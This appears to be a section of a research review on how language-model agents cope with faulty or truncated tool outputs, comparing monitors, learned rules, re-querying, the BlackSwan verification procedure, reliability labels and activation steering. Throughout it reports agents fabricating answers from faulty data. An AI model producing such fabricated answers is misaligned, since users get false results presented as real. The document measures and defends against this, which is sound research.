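How much false alarms matter depends on what follows them. If the agent only repeats a cheap lookup, they cost little. If it replaces the questioned value with its own, it can introduce errors. Suppose this revision corrects a share g of the wrong outputs that the agent flags and spoils a share l of the correct ones. It improves the results overall only if

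πhg > (1 − π)fl

At a 2% error rate and with Kraishan's figures, revisions help overall only if l is less than about 4.5% of g. Even if the agent corrected every wrong output it flagged, the revisions would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about one in 22 of the correct outputs it flagged. Such losses do occur, since one of Yang's models lost much of its accuracy on correct search results when told to compare tool outputs with memory. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also warns that systems that automatically revise their work using imprecise feedback can end up worse than if they had done nothing.

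## Which other checks catch what the model's own check misses?

Checks that use code, rules or new evidence catch many errors that a model misses when it rereads its own work. Code can confirm that a number in the answer came from a tool, and rules learned from past outputs can flag an impossible value. Each check catches only certain kinds of error, and most miss truncated data.

### Checking the final answer in code

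Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor their four agents. After an error appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed every later step and could advise the agent up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that would never succeed. The final answer then went through a four-part check, with three parts written as ordinary code.

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool outputs. It objects if none of them appears.
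2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the program asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and objects to a mismatch. This runs before grounding can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. **Drift.** In the remaining cases, a model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked. Its prompt tells it not to judge the numbers.

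When the monitor objects to an answer, the agent may revise and resubmit it once. The objection doesn't block the answer, so a correct answer can still go through after a mistaken objection. Mistaken objections were common in the monitor's early version.

The table shows percentages of runs with a fault. The last row covers only runs with truncated data.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the drift step | Full monitor |
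|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| Fabricated, truncated data | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

The two Llama agents improved most. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for the smaller one and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly became more cautious. Its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, so its honest failures rose by 12.6 points. The recomputing step lost some correct answers because its code misread tasks that asked for a value derived from a total, such as a sum converted to another currency.

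The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. It used most of these calls to supervise the agent during the task, and at most one for the final check. Since the advice and the final check worked together, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the final check.

The checks mostly missed truncated data because the answers were correct for the rows received. Code that adds up revenue from the half table also gets $32,000, and that answer addresses the question. Truncated output also contains no error message to trigger the monitor, which did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

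The grounding check also passes an answer with one real figure and one invented figure, because the code flags an answer only if it finds none of the main values. It doesn't check what a value refers to either, so a real revenue figure attached to the wrong store would pass.

### Checking each output against rules

A program can also test a tool output as soon as it arrives, before the agent builds on it. The system in *Outcome Monitors* does this with rules learned from fault-free runs. For ToolMaze, the researchers used 400 such runs and kept each test task out of the runs that supplied its rules. The rules require, for example, that:

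- a field that was present in every earlier output is present again,
- a price that was always positive is still positive,
- the flight number in the output matches the one in the call,
- the currency is one that the tool has returned before,
- two numerical fields f and g keep a fixed relation, g = αf + β, that held in at least four earlier outputs.

Learning 15,041 rules took under two seconds and required no model calls. Some of the rules may hold only by coincidence. For example, one linked a basket's subtotal to the number of items in it, and a valid order could break that rule if its items had different prices.

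When an output breaks a rule, the program passes it to the agent unchanged, with a short notice that the agent can ignore. The notice names the field at fault and lists the tools the agent could use next, including the same tool again.

Across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, the notices raised completion from 35 to 90 of 320 runs (10.9% to 28.1%) on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent errors. With the notices, 62 runs succeeded that would otherwise have failed, and seven failed that would otherwise have succeeded. The prompt told agents to consider whether tool outputs were coherent in both conditions, so that general instruction doesn't explain the gain. Two of the models gained about as much from the notices with extended reasoning switched on.

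The gains varied across tests. The table shows the results for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The retail tasks come from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. AppWorld simulates everyday applications such as email and payments.

| Test | Completed without notices | Completed with notices |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, silent errors | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| Retail, impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
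| Retail, totals that do not add up | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, missing field or wrong data type | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| ToolMaze, errors modelled on real incidents | 54 of 80 | 54 of 80 |

The notices helped when the error would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. When most runs succeeded without them, the notices harmed as many runs as they rescued. With the faulty retail totals, for instance, they rescued nine runs and harmed nine.

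A further test gave two DeepSeek models a general warning with every tool output, either with or without the list of tools. They completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 with both the warning and the list. Most of the gain came from one model, but it suggests that a warning does little unless the agent also knows what to do next. The cross-check in *Sell Me This Stock* failed in a similar way, as the agent identified the altered data and used it anyway. However, ToolMaze provides a substitute for many of its tools, while many real systems have only one source for a given fact.

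The rules raised far fewer false alarms than agents do. They flagged 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent errors and 1.39% of correct outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the share of alarms that are true is

0.02 × 0.796 / (0.02 × 0.796 + 0.98 × 0.0139) ≈ 0.54

compared with 4% for the agents' own reactions in Kraishan's trials. That figure depends on errors that the rules can express. For the errors modelled on real incidents, the researchers had someone who hadn't seen the rules write the alterations, and detection fell to about 46%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rules caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. They missed all eight truncated outputs.

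False alarms can still do damage. In runs without faults, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the notices, but the notices rescued five runs and harmed five. The 95% intervals allow for a loss of up to 5.26 points on clean tasks and a gain of as little as 11.25 points on faulty ones. In that worst case, the notices help overall only if the share π of tasks with a fault satisfies

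11.25π > 5.26(1 − π)

which means that about 32% of tasks would need to contain a fault. At the central estimates, the notices do no net harm at any fault rate.

The notices have a clearer advantage in cost. They added 7% to the price of running the agents, while a reviewer model added 498%. Over 160 runs, completions rose from 29 to 53 with the notices and to 35 with the reviewer. The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, because this one was adapted from an earlier system that examines the agent's calls before they run, rather than their outputs.

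### Fetching new evidence or rethinking the old

An agent that suspects a problem can query its source again or reconsider what it already has. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, compared these two responses using Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. During a run, they showed the agent an outdated description of its surroundings, from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two identical copies and intervened in only one.

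A "refresh" made the agent look around again and added the new description to its context. "Replanning" had it reconsider its next actions using what it already had. In a third version, the program made the new query but hid the result from the agent. The table shows the change in success rate over 67 tasks, in percentage points.

| Intervention | After an outdated output, four actions later | After a correct output, at once |
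|---|---|---|
| Refresh | +13.4 | −9.0 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | +10.4 | −6.0 |
| Replanning | +1.5 | −14.9 |

Replanning brought no clear benefit after an outdated output and did the most harm after a correct one. But the experiment doesn't show that the visible refresh helped by providing new evidence, because the hidden refresh worked nearly as well and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the visible one did. By the time of the refresh, the agent had taken four more actions and probably already had newer information. The extra query may have helped by interrupting an unproductive sequence of actions, although the study doesn't establish this.

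Average effects also don't show how often a refresh does harm. In a larger set of 106 tasks, an immediate refresh rescued 17 runs and harmed 10 after an outdated output, and rescued two and harmed six after a correct one. Neither average effect was clearly different from zero.

Xiao and colleagues therefore built a program that decides when to refresh. It estimates the probability that the agent has received a faulty output, the probability p₀ that the run will succeed if left alone, and the probability p₁ that it will succeed after a refresh. It then weighs a possible rescue against a possible harm:

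u = (1 − p₀)p₁ − λp₀(1 − p₁)

With λ = 2, harm counts twice as much as rescue. If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, then u = 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, so the program does not refresh, even though a refresh would raise the predicted chance of success. It refreshes only if u is at least zero and the probabilities of a faulty output and of failure are both high enough.

On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, this program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming two. It never intervened after a correct output. A simpler program that refreshed whenever an output looked suspicious rescued six runs and harmed none when it intervened about as often. The difference between the two programs is within the margin of error, so predicting the outcome of a refresh has not been shown to work better than detecting the fault.

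### Looking for evidence against a planned action

A model can also check its work more effectively by looking for evidence that it is wrong. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure based on this idea, called BlackSwan. BlackSwan tests planned actions, not tool outputs, and the experimenters didn't corrupt any outputs.

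Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. BlackSwan holds back any action that would change something, such as sending payment requests, and takes the agent through three steps.

1. **Expect.** The agent states what the action should achieve.
2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the planned code. It does so before gathering any new evidence.
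3. **Test.** It looks for evidence of each suspected problem, if necessary by making calls that read data without changing it.

If the evidence confirms any of the problems, the agent drafts a new action. Otherwise it carries out the original action, even if some suspected problems can't be confirmed or ruled out without doing so.

Qwen3.5-27B with BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the 417 harder AppWorld tasks when it could reason at length and 81.5% when it could not. These scores were 14.9 and 25.2 points above the strongest competing methods. One competitor, Accord, uses similar read-only calls but looks for evidence that supports an action. The 14.9-point margin is measured against Accord's published score of 69.8%, because Oh and colleagues' own reconstruction of Accord scored only 63.5%.

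They also varied the search direction and the timing of the suspicions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without extended reasoning.

| The agent looks for | Points to check fixed in advance | Points to check formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Conditions the action requires | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for errors helped only when the agent had to write down its suspicions first. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent otherwise tends to raise only the doubts it expects to settle easily. BlackSwan also led agents to collect more evidence than Accord did. On failed tasks, agents using BlackSwan averaged 0.91 calls per check for information they had not yet read, compared with 0.26 for Accord.

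With three of the four models tested, an agent using the procedure completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without verification, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The procedure rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for Accord. It was more selective about the final action of a task, which it rejected in 20.7% of runs that failed and 2.9% of runs that succeeded.

The same approach might help with tool outputs if an agent listed the ways an output could be wrong and looked for evidence of each. But AppWorld's tools returned accurate results for the test calls. If those results were also corrupted, the agent could dismiss a correct suspicion.

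### Labels, training and steering

Yang and colleagues tested remedies that change the tool output or the model. In one test, they attached labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels when choosing information. The models adopted 75.4% of the false answers without labels, 70.3% with the reliability label "Low", and 74.9% with "High". On questions where agents saw the false answer under both conditions, "Low" reduced adoption by 4.0 points.

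Labels that named a source worked about as well, but the models hardly distinguished between sources. They adopted 72.2% of false answers labelled as coming from Reuters and 71.1% of those labelled as coming from X. Someone also has to know that a result is unreliable to label it "Low". The experimenters knew because they had altered it, while a search company would have to estimate reliability from other evidence.

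Training on successful runs had mixed effects on adoption, and it lowered accuracy with correct search results by 11.0 points in GPT-OSS-20B and 7.2 points in Gemma 4 31B. Training on pairs of responses lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from feedback on its own responses, raised adoption and lowered accuracy in Gemma 4 12B in all three versions tested.

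In activation steering, the experimenters added v, the average difference between activations after altered and correct calculations, to the activations h as the model wrote:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the model harder toward the state associated with altered outputs. At α = 0.25, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer altered results and gave more correct answers, and it lost no accuracy when the code executor worked properly. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B also adopted fewer altered results, but without a similar gain in correct answers. At the largest α, all three models lost accuracy even when the outputs were correct.

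### What each check needs

| Check | What it needs | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the answer's values in tool outputs | Values that code can extract | A real figure attached to the wrong store |
| Recomputing a total | Complete, structured data and a known operation | Missing rows |
| Rules learned from past outputs | Correct earlier outputs with regular fields | A wrong price within the normal range |
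| Querying again | A source that the fault no longer affects | A fault that persists |
| Looking for evidence against an action | Accurate information from other calls | A problem the agent never suspects |
| Reliability labels | Separate knowledge of which sources are unreliable | A false result labelled "High" |

Truncated data calls for a combination of these. If the database stores the number of rows separately, code can compare that number with the number of rows the agent received and show the agent any mismatch. The comparison requires structured data, a second source for the count and a rule that the two numbers must agree. It would fail if the same fault also lowered the stored count. Kaynar's monitor included no such comparison.
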